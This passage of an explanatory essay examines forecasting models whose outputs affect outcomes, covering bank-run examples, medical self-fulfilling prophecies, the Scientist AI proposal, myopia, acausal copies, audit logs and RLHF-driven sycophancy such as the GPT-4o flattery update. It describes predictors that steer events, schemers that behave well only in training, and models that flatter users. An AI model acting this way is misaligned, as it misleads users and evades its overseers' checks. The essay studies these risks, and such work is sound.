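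The influence term stays out of this process only if the predictors are really separate. If both newspapers license the same model, a hidden forecast has a published copy 99% of the time. The repeated-question leak then occurs at nearly its maximum rate, and evolutionary search would favour a forecast of 0.

Having more predictors makes it even harder to observe a world without forecasts, because hiding the forecasts of one predictor out of ten leaves the other nine predictors' forecasts public. Rubi and Johannes argue that even a single predictor could produce the same regress if it forecasts a world in which it doesn't exist, because it would predict that another predictor replaces it, and that predictor would in turn predict its own replacement.

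The organisations could prevent this by sharing one random draw, so that they all withhold their forecasts in the same months. If two organisations each drew independently at 1%, both forecasts would be withheld in only one case in 10,000. But sharing a draw requires competitors to cooperate, and it fails if anyone outside the agreement publishes a good imitation of the withheld forecasts. The Scientist AI design does not yet solve this problem, because Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave interacting Predictors to future work.

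Language models can also read one another's forecasts indirectly, through market prices. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may encounter prediction market prices in its training data or through a search tool and copy them. The paper focuses on fair comparisons between models and people, but a model's own influence could return to it by the same route. If traders read its forecast on Monday and move the price, the model may find the new price on Tuesday and repeat it in an answer that is supposed to be hidden.

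The strength of this effect is still unclear. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies markets where people bet on which words companies will mention in calls with investors, and finds that combining the market price with a language model's estimate improves accuracy. But it tests the method on historical data and does not study feedback effects. To measure them, researchers would have to publish forecasts for a random subset of questions and compare price movements on those questions with price movements on the rest.

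### When deployment outcomes become the next dataset

A fixed record protects only the run that uses it. Developers eventually want to train another model on recent data, and Bengio and colleagues allow that data to include outcomes of deployment as ordinary observations. They point out that a predictor gains nothing in its own run by manipulating data that people will collect afterwards. This is true of each run, but it doesn't establish what will happen over a series of runs.

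The formal definition of consequence-invariance has the same limit. While the first predictor is training, a panic next March is still in the future, so an admissible reshuffling can swap it for an equally probable event. By the next run, the panic is part of the recorded past, which every admissible reshuffling leaves unchanged. Both runs can be consequence-invariant even though the first predictor helped create the second one's data.

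Suppose a simple predictor learns only how often runs occur. Trained on 100 months without published forecasts, it outputs 0.20. The newspaper prints that figure for the next 100 months, and runs occur in 22% of them. A second predictor trained on all 200 months outputs 0.21. If the newspaper prints each new forecast for 100 months and the developer trains the next predictor on all the months so far, the third predictor outputs 0.215 and the tenth 0.228. The forecasts still approach 0.25, but more slowly than if the developer retrained on the latest outcomes alone.

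If the training data also recorded which forecasts the newspaper printed, the predictor could in principle separate the two kinds of month, but the difference between 20% and 22% is hard to detect. It would take about 3,300 months of each kind for the gap to be twice its standard error. And if the newspaper never stops publishing, all the months without a forecast are old, so the data can't establish whether depositors would behave differently without one today.

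### A hospital that trains on its own decisions

In medicine, a forecast can change who receives treatment, and hospitals keep records of what happened to those patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with better forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

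The next table adds illustrative survival rates and assumes half the patients have fast-growing tumours. The last row gives the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
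|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Survival, all patients | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model causes additional deaths, yet its AUC rises because it had already given those patients the worse forecasts.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only the group with the higher forecast. If treatment never lowers the chance of the forecast outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall. When the outcome is a good one, such as survival, the model does harm if the hospital withdraws a treatment that was helping one group or introduces one that hurts it. In simulations of treatments that were beneficial on average, the AUC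 of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even when treatment did not work much better in one group than in the other.

Checking the model's calibration would reveal the change in this example. A model is calibrated if events it forecasts at 40% happen 40% of the time, but this one forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatment decision that mattered.

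They consider one deployment without retraining, but retraining makes the harm harder to see. A second model, trained on the new records, correctly forecasts 0.20 for patients with fast-growing tumours. The centre continues to withhold their treatment, so the second model is calibrated both on its training data and after deployment. This is consistent with the theorem, because the second model did not change treatment. The first model caused the harm, and the warning disappeared when the centre replaced that model.

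If a hospital starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients begin to look low-risk in its records. A new model trained on the records might then lead the hospital to stop treating such patients. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a real dataset in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively.

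A record can mislead later models even if a forecast made no difference to the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change what happens from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient who would have died even with treatment, the record of the death still doesn't show whether treatment would have failed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients with a forecast survival below 10%, such as some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improves, the hospital's records will not show that these patients could now benefit from it.

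*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes, as a possible remedy, giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would reduce the leak but not close it. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast in 90% of the bank's recorded months. Repeated training with equal weights would bring the forecast to about 0.239. Giving those months one tenth of the weight would bring it to about 0.213, still above the probability of 0.20 when no one reads the forecast.

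A more reliable method is to keep producing cases without forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They propose it to test whether the model helps patients, but the group without access would also supply training data that the forecasts haven't influenced. Like erasure, this method requires some people to go without the forecast.

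They also suggest forecasting what would happen under each treatment. In the radiotherapy example, neither set of records is enough on its own, because the old records contain no untreated patients and the new ones contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. Combining them gives an estimated survival of 0.40 with treatment and 0.20 without it, but this comparison is valid only if nothing else changed between the two periods.

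### Keeping the predictor that did well

A developer who chooses learning rates, saved versions or finished models by their results after deployment restores the influence term. Treutlein and Hudson warned about such outer searches, and earlier experiments supported their warning.

Krueger and colleagues built small tests in which a learner could improve its results either by doing the intended task or by changing the data it would see later. They called an incentive hidden if it was present but the learner behaved as though it were not. In one test, the learner predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best immediate prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other was not random at the next step. Doing this added at least 0.25 to the immediate squared error, but reduced total error over time if the other number's variance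 was greater than 0.25.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same loss function and added only an outer selection process, population-based training. It runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often began to give the worse prediction to get an easier task later.

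In another test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more at the current step but lowered the next step's reward by a full point. The learner was supposed to consider only its current reward, and therefore to defect. With ordinary training it did, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Frequent selection and large populations made cooperation more common.

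Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step, so looking further ahead was only part of the explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favored cooperation because of a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before, so its current reward tends to be higher.

A test of this explanation used Q-learning with no outer selection. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time, although it was set to ignore future rewards. Cooperation required a specially chosen starting state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without them, the learner always defected. The result shows that a short horizon in the code doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

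The third experiment simulated a news site. A small neural network predicted which article each visitor would click. Showing an article increased the visitor's interest in its topic, and visitors who liked what they saw were more likely to return. These effects were built into the simulation, so some change in the audience was inevitable. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted visitors' interests further. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below that.

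Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. A learner that makes its environment easier then leaves the benefit to the next one, so selection no longer favours that behaviour. Swapping brought the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests down to nearly its ordinary level, although with 10 learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed. But in the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in the audience. The copies had become different from each other, so a learner that suited one might not suit the next.

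Context swapping would not protect the bank either, because a published forecast affects the same month's outcome. A predictor that announces 0 benefits from doing so before it moves to another bank. The developer would still have to compare the candidates on one shared record.

Selection by people can have the same effect, although short trials limit it. Suppose a developer has one predictor that reports 0.25 and another that reports 0.20, and prints each one's forecasts at a different set of banks. The first is self-consistent but has the higher expected loss, 0.1875 compared with 0.172. With 100 monthly results for each, the developer picks the predictor that reports 0.20 only about 68% of the time because of chance. With 1,000 results each, this rises to about 93%. A large forecasting service could collect that many results quickly.

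Bengio and colleagues forbid the developer to choose this way, but their rule doesn't bind customers. If newspapers cancel subscriptions to the services with the worst published records, they are running an evolutionary search over forecasting companies. An independent body could reduce this selection pressure by publishing scores based only on hidden forecasts.

### What an audit would have to log

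Most of these routes run outside the training code, so an auditor could not rule out leaks by examining that code alone.

| Possible leak | What the developer would have to log |
|---|---|
| Repeated or related questions | Every answer released before the scored event resolved, when and to whom, and the rule for grouping questions, fixed in advance |
| Other predictors | Public forecasts of the same event, and any shared models, data or market prices behind them |
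| Later datasets | For each outcome, which forecasts the decision makers could see and what they decided |
| Selection | Every comparison between models or settings, including discarded ones, and the data used for it |

The developer would also have to commit to the random draws in advance, for example by depositing them with an outside party, so that nobody could repeat a draw after seeing the answer. For an archive, the log would have to show that each outcome happened before the predictor published its first forecast, and before any earlier model did if the developer wanted to exclude that model's effects too.

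Statistical tests are a weak substitute for such a log. An engineer could randomly raise or lower all of the predictor's answers about each bank by 0.1, then check whether the frequency of runs changed accordingly in the supposedly hidden cases. If 10% of those cases leaked, the frequency would differ by only 1.2 percentage points between banks with raised answers and banks with lowered ones. Detecting that difference at twice its standard error would require about 18,000 hidden cases, or 1.8 million questions at an erasure rate of 1%. With a complete log of released answers, an auditor who checked 30 hidden cases would have a 96% chance of finding at least one leak at the same leak rate.

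## Why a blind signal does not settle how the predictor behaves

Suppose an auditor checks every log and finds no leak, so no outcome that the predictor caused ever affected its training. The engineer still does not know how the finished predictor chooses its forecasts, because predictors that would behave very differently once people read their forecasts can earn identical scores in training.

### Two predictors with the same record

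Suppose two predictors are trained on an archive of months in which no newspaper printed a forecast and runs occurred 20% of the time. The first reports its estimate of the probability of a run. The second reports whichever forecast it expects to score best after readers react to it. There were no reactions to forecasts in the archive, so both report 0.20 and have the same loss. Once the newspaper prints their forecasts, the first still reports 0.20, but the second reports 0.

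Rubi and Johannes call a predictor consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its forecast when choosing what to forecast, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account. They call the problem underspecification because the training data are consistent with both kinds of predictor and so do not determine which one the engineer gets.

A predictor can know how depositors would react to a forecast of 0.9 and still be consequence-blind, as long as that knowledge doesn't influence the forecast it gives when asked about the bank. The Scientist AI design requires the predictor to have this knowledge.

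Asking about a month in which the forecast stays hidden doesn't guarantee consequence-blindness either. Rubi and Johannes compare the question to asking someone whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about fiction, but the person may answer to impress their friends. A predictor could likewise understand that the question is about an imaginary month and still choose its answer for its effects on the real world.

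An engineer might try to keep the predictor from learning that anyone reads its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes consider this safer but very hard, since a capable system might infer that it has readers from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a 2019 forum post, Steven Byrnes calls it impossible to remove everything about AI and its uses from the training data. Removing that material would also leave a Scientist AI unable to assess its own answers.

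There is some reason to expect training to produce the honest predictor anyway. Both predictors must estimate the probability of a run, but the other one then does further calculations that never improve its training score. Rubi and Johannes think truthful reporting therefore has the advantage of being simpler. How much this matters depends on how strongly training favours simple models and whether the extra calculations are useful for anything else.

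### Myopic and far-sighted predictors

A predictor is myopic if it tries only to do well on the question it is currently answering. Far-sighted predictors can fit the archive equally well. One might try to maximise its total score over all the questions it will ever answer. It would then benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions if every answer earned points, or from people asking less if every error lost points. In either case, it might give a worse forecast now to influence what people ask later.

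Another predictor might have the goal of making its earlier forecasts come true. If it had put the probability of a bank run in March at 0.9, it could answer a depositor's question in mid-March in a way that starts one. It would have no such opportunity when training on the archive, so it would look the same in training as a predictor that only tries to forecast as well as it can.

Myopia would prevent both kinds of behaviour, but a myopic predictor can still steer the event it is forecasting. For example, the consequence-aware predictor that reports 0 at the bank is myopic, because it benefits in the same month. Rubi and Johannes think myopia is probably necessary for safety, and perhaps nearly sufficient if predictors don't do much harm when they choose among self-consistent forecasts.

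In *Partial Agency*, another forum post from 2019, Abram Demski explains why gradient descent tends to discourage far-sighted steering. In the earlier takeover example, publishing 0.9 leads the government to take over the bank, which ends the runs. If the takeover comes at the end of January, publishing 0.9 instead of the self-consistent 0.25 raises January's expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.298 but lowers the expected loss in every later month from 0.1875 to 0. A predictor that minimized its total loss over all the months would therefore publish 0.9.

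Gradient descent works against this. On average, the January update lowers the forecast from 0.9, because the probability of a run is only 0.64. The later updates strengthen the parts of the network that forecast calm after a takeover, whether or not those parts helped to cause it. Demski likens the parts that didn't help to parasites, because they are strengthened without having been weakened in January. The parts that caused the takeover therefore tend to lose influence, unless they also produce the later forecasts of calm. Reinforcement learning that credits the January forecast with later rewards would remove this protection.

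A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post thought predictors would obviously be myopic by default. A co-author replied that this was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes towards myopia and nobody can currently guarantee it. This is compatible with Demski's argument, which concerns forecasts that affect later questions. When trained on a fixed archive, a far-sighted predictor gains nothing from a bad forecast, so it never gives one and the gradient has nothing to correct.

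### Copies that reason alike

Predictors can also differ in what they count as a consequence. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares its options by what each would cause and treats everything else as fixed. An acausal reasoner also considers what its choice indicates about events it doesn't cause, such as the choices of its copies.

In the earlier prediction market, a hundred traders who each considered only their own effect settled at about 0.246. If the traders are copies of one model and reason acausally, each expects the others to report whatever it reports, so each chooses as though it controlled the whole average, and all report 0. This requires no communication or training on a joint score.

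Acausal reasoning can also undo the benefits of myopia. In the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, a myopic acausal reasoner could cooperate because cooperating is evidence that it also cooperated at the previous step. A predictor could similarly accept a slightly worse forecast because its past and future copies would then do the same for it. On historical data, a capable acausal predictor would give the same answers as a causal one.

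Rubi and Johannes describe consequence-blindness as following a "lonely causal decision theory". The causal part makes the predictor ignore what its choice indicates about its copies. The lonely part makes it ignore its influence on other agents, on the assumption that a forecast can affect the world only through them. For that assumption to hold, "agents" must include machines that respond to the forecast. If a computer automatically froze all withdrawals whenever the published forecast reached 0.3, a predictor that ignored only its influence on people could still use the computer to prevent a run.

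All the predictors in the next table report 0.20 on the archive.

| Predictor | Forecast once people read it |
|---|---|
| Consequence-blind | 0.20 |
| Consequence-aware, myopic | 0 |
| Consequence-aware, counts later months | 0.9 once, if this causes the takeover |
| One of 100 consequence-aware traders, causal | About 0.246 |
| One of 100 consequence-aware traders, acausal | 0 |

### Does general ability bring goals?

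A consequentialist predictor would choose its outputs for their effects and use any route that serves its goal. It would be an example of what *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls mesa-optimization, in which a learned model is itself an optimizer whose objective may differ from the loss function used to train it.

Some AI safety researchers expect very capable predictors to become consequentialists even under a blind signal. Their argument has four steps:

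1. Hard prediction problems favour general methods of reasoning over large collections of special rules.
2. A general predictor constantly makes internal choices, such as which evidence to examine and how long to keep calculating. Training shapes these choices to serve accuracy.
3. A sufficiently capable predictor knows that people will read its forecasts, and that it could forecast better with more computing power.
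4. A system that already uses every means it has to be accurate will use these new means too, so it will steer outcomes and try to acquire resources.

The last step is the most doubtful. Choosing which evidence to examine improves a forecast through effects inside the program, whereas frightening depositors improves it through events outside. Byrnes's 2021 forum post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls the first kind of processing "within-universe" and the second "4th-wall-breaking". A predictor that guesses answers already fixed in an archive needs only the first kind, and Byrnes wrote that there is "nothing in gradient descent pushing the algorithm to make that leap" to the second.

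Byrnes adds that backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, follows only the operations that the programmers intended. If a predictor accidentally altered the computer memory that held the correct answer, its loss would fall, but backpropagation would not trace the fall to that alteration. Training would be as likely to drop the behavior as to keep it, whereas trial-and-error learning would keep it and improve it.

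Gradient descent also builds a model gradually, and a partly formed schemer makes mistakes. Suppose one part of a network lowers the bank forecast from 0.20 to 0 whenever it classifies the forecast as one that people will read, and that this classification is wrong in 1% of training cases. Each mistake adds 0.04 to the expected loss, or 0.0004 averaged over all cases. With a blind signal, steering doesn't lower the loss elsewhere to make up for this, so the gradient pushes against that part of the network. If the engineer instead trained on published months with a method that keeps the influence term, steering would lower the loss in those months from 0.172 to 0.10, which would easily outweigh the mistakes.

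But a model that can reliably tell training from deployment makes no such mistakes. As its error rate falls from 1% towards zero, the training pressure against the scheme also falls towards zero, but the model still tends to steer after deployment. Training can lower the loss either by removing the scheme or by making the model better at recognising training cases. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that existing AI systems can sometimes detect when they are being evaluated, and perhaps even when they are being trained.

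Sceptics answer that not scheming is easier to learn than scheming without getting caught. They also point out that the rejoinder applies equally to a predictor that forecasts perfectly in training and crashes on its first day of use. That predictor would also have a perfect training loss, but nobody expects training to produce it. Anyone who expects steering in particular therefore has to explain why training would produce it.

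One explanation is that a system with a long-term goal has a reason to forecast well during training, so the same mechanism would produce both its good forecasts and its later steering. A commenter on *Partial Agency* suggested that such systems may be simpler than ones that ignore some of their influence. Demski agreed that manipulators might therefore be common in practice, even if enough training would eventually eliminate them. He warned that his argument about parasites doesn't rule out a learned planner, which could give myopic answers throughout training while caring about something else.

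A schemer can recognise some training arrangements more easily than others. If an archive ends in 2020, the schemer can tell from any question about a later month that training is over. Under the erasure scheme, a predictor can't tell which answers will be hidden, so one that reports 0 in ordinary months must also report 0 in hidden ones, where it loses 0.04 each time.

Even erasure gives little protection against a predictor that misbehaves only on one decisive occasion. If 1% of forecasts are erased, the forecast on that occasion has only a 1% chance of staying hidden. Otherwise, people read it before any update can correct the predictor.

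### Choosing the answer with the easiest sequel

A language model might give manipulative answers without having a goal. Developers train such models to predict missing words, and in a 2019 post Byrnes considers what could happen if a model's answer determined the text it received next. Suppose an engineer asks a model to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is …" and then gives it journal articles about whatever it names. Articles about pyrite are confusing, and articles about hematite are clear. If the model scores possible answers by how coherent the whole continuation is, it may output "hematite" because the articles that follow are easier to predict.

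A commenter objected that a model with consistent probabilities would not favor words that make the later text easier to predict. Suppose the model gives "pyrite" a probability of 0.6 and "hematite" 0.4. Pyrite is followed by one of 100 equally likely articles, and hematite by one of two. Each pyrite continuation has a probability of 0.006, and each hematite continuation has 0.2. A program that searches for the most probable continuation will pick hematite. A model that draws its next word at random according to its probabilities will produce "pyrite" 60% of the time, however hard the articles are to predict. The safeguard therefore depends partly on how the developer selects text from the model after training.

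Byrnes accepted the logic but worried that practical systems would use imperfect shortcuts, as people do. In a reply to *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, the commenter also argued that gradient descent would discourage any manipulative answer that was a poor prediction, even if it made later text easier to predict. By 2021, Byrnes had come to see the problem as one reasoning error among many and expected further learning to correct it.

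### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues accept that a planner might emerge inside their Predictor. They respond by estimating how many possible predictors would be dangerous, whatever goes on inside them, and asking whether blind training would favour the dangerous ones.

A predictor's residual risk is how much the log-odds of a chosen harmful event H increase if people use the predictor behind its safety check, compared with withholding every answer. The probabilities of H in both cases come from the posterior. A predictor is dangerous if its residual risk exceeds a chosen threshold. For example, if the probability of H is 0.1% when every answer is withheld and the threshold is ln 2, a predictor is dangerous if it raises that probability above about 0.2%.

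Let A be the set of dangerous predictors and νₜ the distribution of predictors after t training steps, which is random because the starting parameters are random. Bengio and colleagues divide all predictors into narrow bands B with similar training loss. They then define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start of training, so ν₀(A | B) ≤ R_shell for every band.
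- C_bad limits how much training can increase that share, so νₜ(A | B) ≤ C_bad ν₀(A | B) for every band and every step.

The theorem states that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof adds up the bands:

νₜ(A) = Σ νₜ(A | B) νₜ(B)

≤ Σ C_bad ν₀(A | B) νₜ(B)

≤ C_bad R_shell Σ νₜ(B)

= C_bad R_shell.

The second line uses the definition of C_bad, the third uses the definition of R_shell, and the last holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

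The proof never uses the fact that the models make forecasts or that the signal is blind, so it would work equally well for a set of models defined by a trait unrelated to safety. Only the claims that R_shell and C_bad are small are specific to safety, and Bengio and colleagues support them with informal arguments.

For C_bad, they argue that blind training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if danger were correlated with something that affects training, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss. Consequence-invariance, the symmetry condition described earlier, makes a large C_bad less likely but does not rule it out.

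Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is very small because a dangerous predictor has to make many errors that fit together, which random networks would hardly ever do. It must repeatedly underestimate the risk of harm, or the safety check will withhold its answers. But R_shell is the largest share of schemers in any band, including bands of highly accurate predictors, which random starting parameters almost never produce. It therefore depends on how many of these rare accurate networks are schemers. The argument from general ability implies that many are, while Bengio and colleagues think hardly any are. The theorem cannot settle this disagreement because it takes the share of schemers as an input.

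A geometric calculation in the paper's appendix shows how rare coordinated errors could be. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If there are a million questions, 100 of them matter for the harm, and the arrow points in a random direction, those 100 account on average for one ten-thousandth of its squared length. The probability that they account for at least half is below e^(−1,900,000).

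The errors of a real network don't point in random directions, because one mistaken idea affects the network's answers to every related question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions that contain many predictors and barely change the loss.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

Bengio and colleagues give a second example, in which the Predictor acts as the safety check for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to many initially healthy users, it would have to approve a long series of harmful replies. Suppose this takes 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users, and that 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

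(10⁻²)^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

They call the figure illustrative and note that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, however, an individual error rate of 1% does little to determine R_shell. The share could be anywhere from practically zero to 1%, and it would be 1% if the same 1% of predictors made every error.

An internal goal could make a predictor's errors occur together. Suppose one predictor in a million has a goal that harming the users would serve, and is capable enough to approve every reply that furthers that goal. The share of dangerous predictors is then at least 10⁻⁶, however many approvals the plan requires. Adding users lowers the probability calculated by assuming independent errors, but it doesn't lower this share. Errors can also occur together without such a goal. For example, a predictor that consistently failed to recognise gradual harm would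 make the same mistake with every user.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would either show up in the Predictor's explanations or produce a pattern of errors that increases its training loss. But the increase may be tiny. If training averages over a billion equally weighted questions and each of 10,000 wrong answers adds 0.25 to the loss on its question, the average rises by 0.0000025. Partly for this reason, they require training to give safety questions a minimum share of the total weight.

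They also offer a simpler result that doesn't depend on C_bad or R_shell. At zero loss, the Predictor must match the posterior on every question, including questions about what its own forecasts would cause, so the loss no longer leaves its answers underspecified. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior. It is then safe if a safety check that used the posterior itself would be adequate. But nobody can calculate the posterior exactly or check every question, and a predictor might pass through a dangerous stage before reaching this limit.

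### What experiments would have to show

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes simulations in which predictions affect medical outcomes. The researchers trained a model on a breast cancer dataset, used its predictions to simulate outcomes, and trained a second model on those outcomes that takes the prediction into account when estimating what will happen. They then changed only the rule for choosing a prediction, so that it selected for a particular outcome instead of accuracy, and the same model steered patients towards that outcome. The results, averaged over 25 runs, show that a model that accounts for a forecast's influence can be used either to predict accurately or to steer outcomes. They don't show whether a predictor would learn to steer on its own, because the researchers supplied the rule that made it do so.

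The experiments by Krueger and colleagues come closer, since small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited their influence on later data. But those networks could not read or reason about their own deployment. A more direct test would train a capable model where forecasts have no effect, tell it how readers react to forecasts, and then publish its forecasts.

The test must also distinguish steering from an honest allowance for readers' reactions. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.25 if nobody reads the forecast and

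f(p) = 0.25 + s(p − 0.25)

if people do, where s measures how strongly they react. An honest predictor reports 0.25 for every s, whether it forecasts a month without readers or looks for a self-consistent forecast. A predictor that maximises its expected squared-error score lowers its forecast as s rises.

| Strength of reaction s | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
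| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.219 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.063 |

An engineer could vary s at random and check whether the forecasts follow the last column. If they did, the model would be consequence-aware despite its blind training. If they stayed at 0.25, that would be evidence of honesty in situations like the test, but the model might have recognised the test or might steer only rarely. Even after 10,000 tests without any steering, the model could still steer in up to about 0.03% of similar cases, at 95% confidence.

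Byrnes proposed an experiment in 2019 to test whether ordinary language models favour answers that lead to predictable text. An engineer could run the solar-cell example with two groups of models. In the first group, each model's answer would determine which articles it received next, while models in the second would receive randomly chosen articles. If only the first group came to prefer hematite, the preference would be a response to the models' influence on their own inputs.

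Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the bound on dangerous predictors by training many predictors from different random starts, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be weak evidence for it. An engineer would need to train about three million predictors independently, and correctly judge them all safe, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also suggest checking whether gradients or other quantities visible in training predict which of several equally accurate predictors are dangerous. If so, even a blind signal could favour the dangerous ones by accident.

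## What fine-tuning and user feedback do to the property

Developers usually train a model in several stages, first on a large body of data and then on something narrower, such as holding a helpful conversation. The later training is called fine-tuning. If any later stage scores the effects of the model's answers on people, the training as a whole is no longer blind, however careful the first stage was. Such training fails the formal definition, consequence-invariance, which requires every update to treat equally probable futures alike. A reward for pleasing readers favours a future with a pleased reader over an equally probable one with an annoyed reader. But we can't predict from the definition how much steering a later stage will produce, or how quickly.

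### Approval as a reward

Most developers of chat models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. The answer causes the rater's reaction, so the training signal isn't blind to the effects of the model's outputs. Bengio and colleagues argue that RLHF and training on human text push models towards steering people instead of answering honestly.

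Some human input avoids this problem. If an expert writes the correct answer without seeing the model's answer, the model's answer can't affect the label. The timing of a rating matters too. A reader who rates a forecast immediately can reward only its effect on their mood and beliefs, but one who rates it a month later may also reward its effect on the bank.

The earlier startup example shows how approval can combine with accuracy. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 each come true if announced, and blind training has settled on 0.1. The developer now adds a reward of w whenever the founder gives a thumbs-up, which she does with probability 0.3 + 0.6p. With squared error and a stop-gradient on the outcome, the gradient becomes

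2(f(p) − p) + 0.6w.

| Weight on approval, w | Forecast after training | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.31 | 1 | 0.95 |

Up to a weight of 0.30, approval makes the forecast too optimistic. At 0.31, approval outweighs the accuracy term at every point on the way up, so the forecast passes the tipping point and climbs to 1. A developer who raised the weight gradually would get little warning. The forecast this founder likes also happens to help her company, but approval from a patient who likes to hear that a symptom will clear up without treatment would push the forecast in the same way.

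There is good evidence that people prefer agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them too much. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

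The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Participants also rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher.

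The answers therefore changed what people believed, and people gave higher ratings to the answers that misled them. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on those ratings, so their experiments show that the incentive exists but not how strongly a model would respond to it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and included fresher data. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

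OpenAI's explanation resembles the startup example. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. But this was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so we can't determine from it how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy and missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. Users' reactions are a poor check on a model trained to please users, because a model that has learned to flatter will tend to get good reactions.

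OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It later added that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. These measures may well reduce flattery, but they don't make the training signal blind to the effects of the model's outputs, because a reward that balances approval against other goals still depends on how people react.

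### Training on feedback from users

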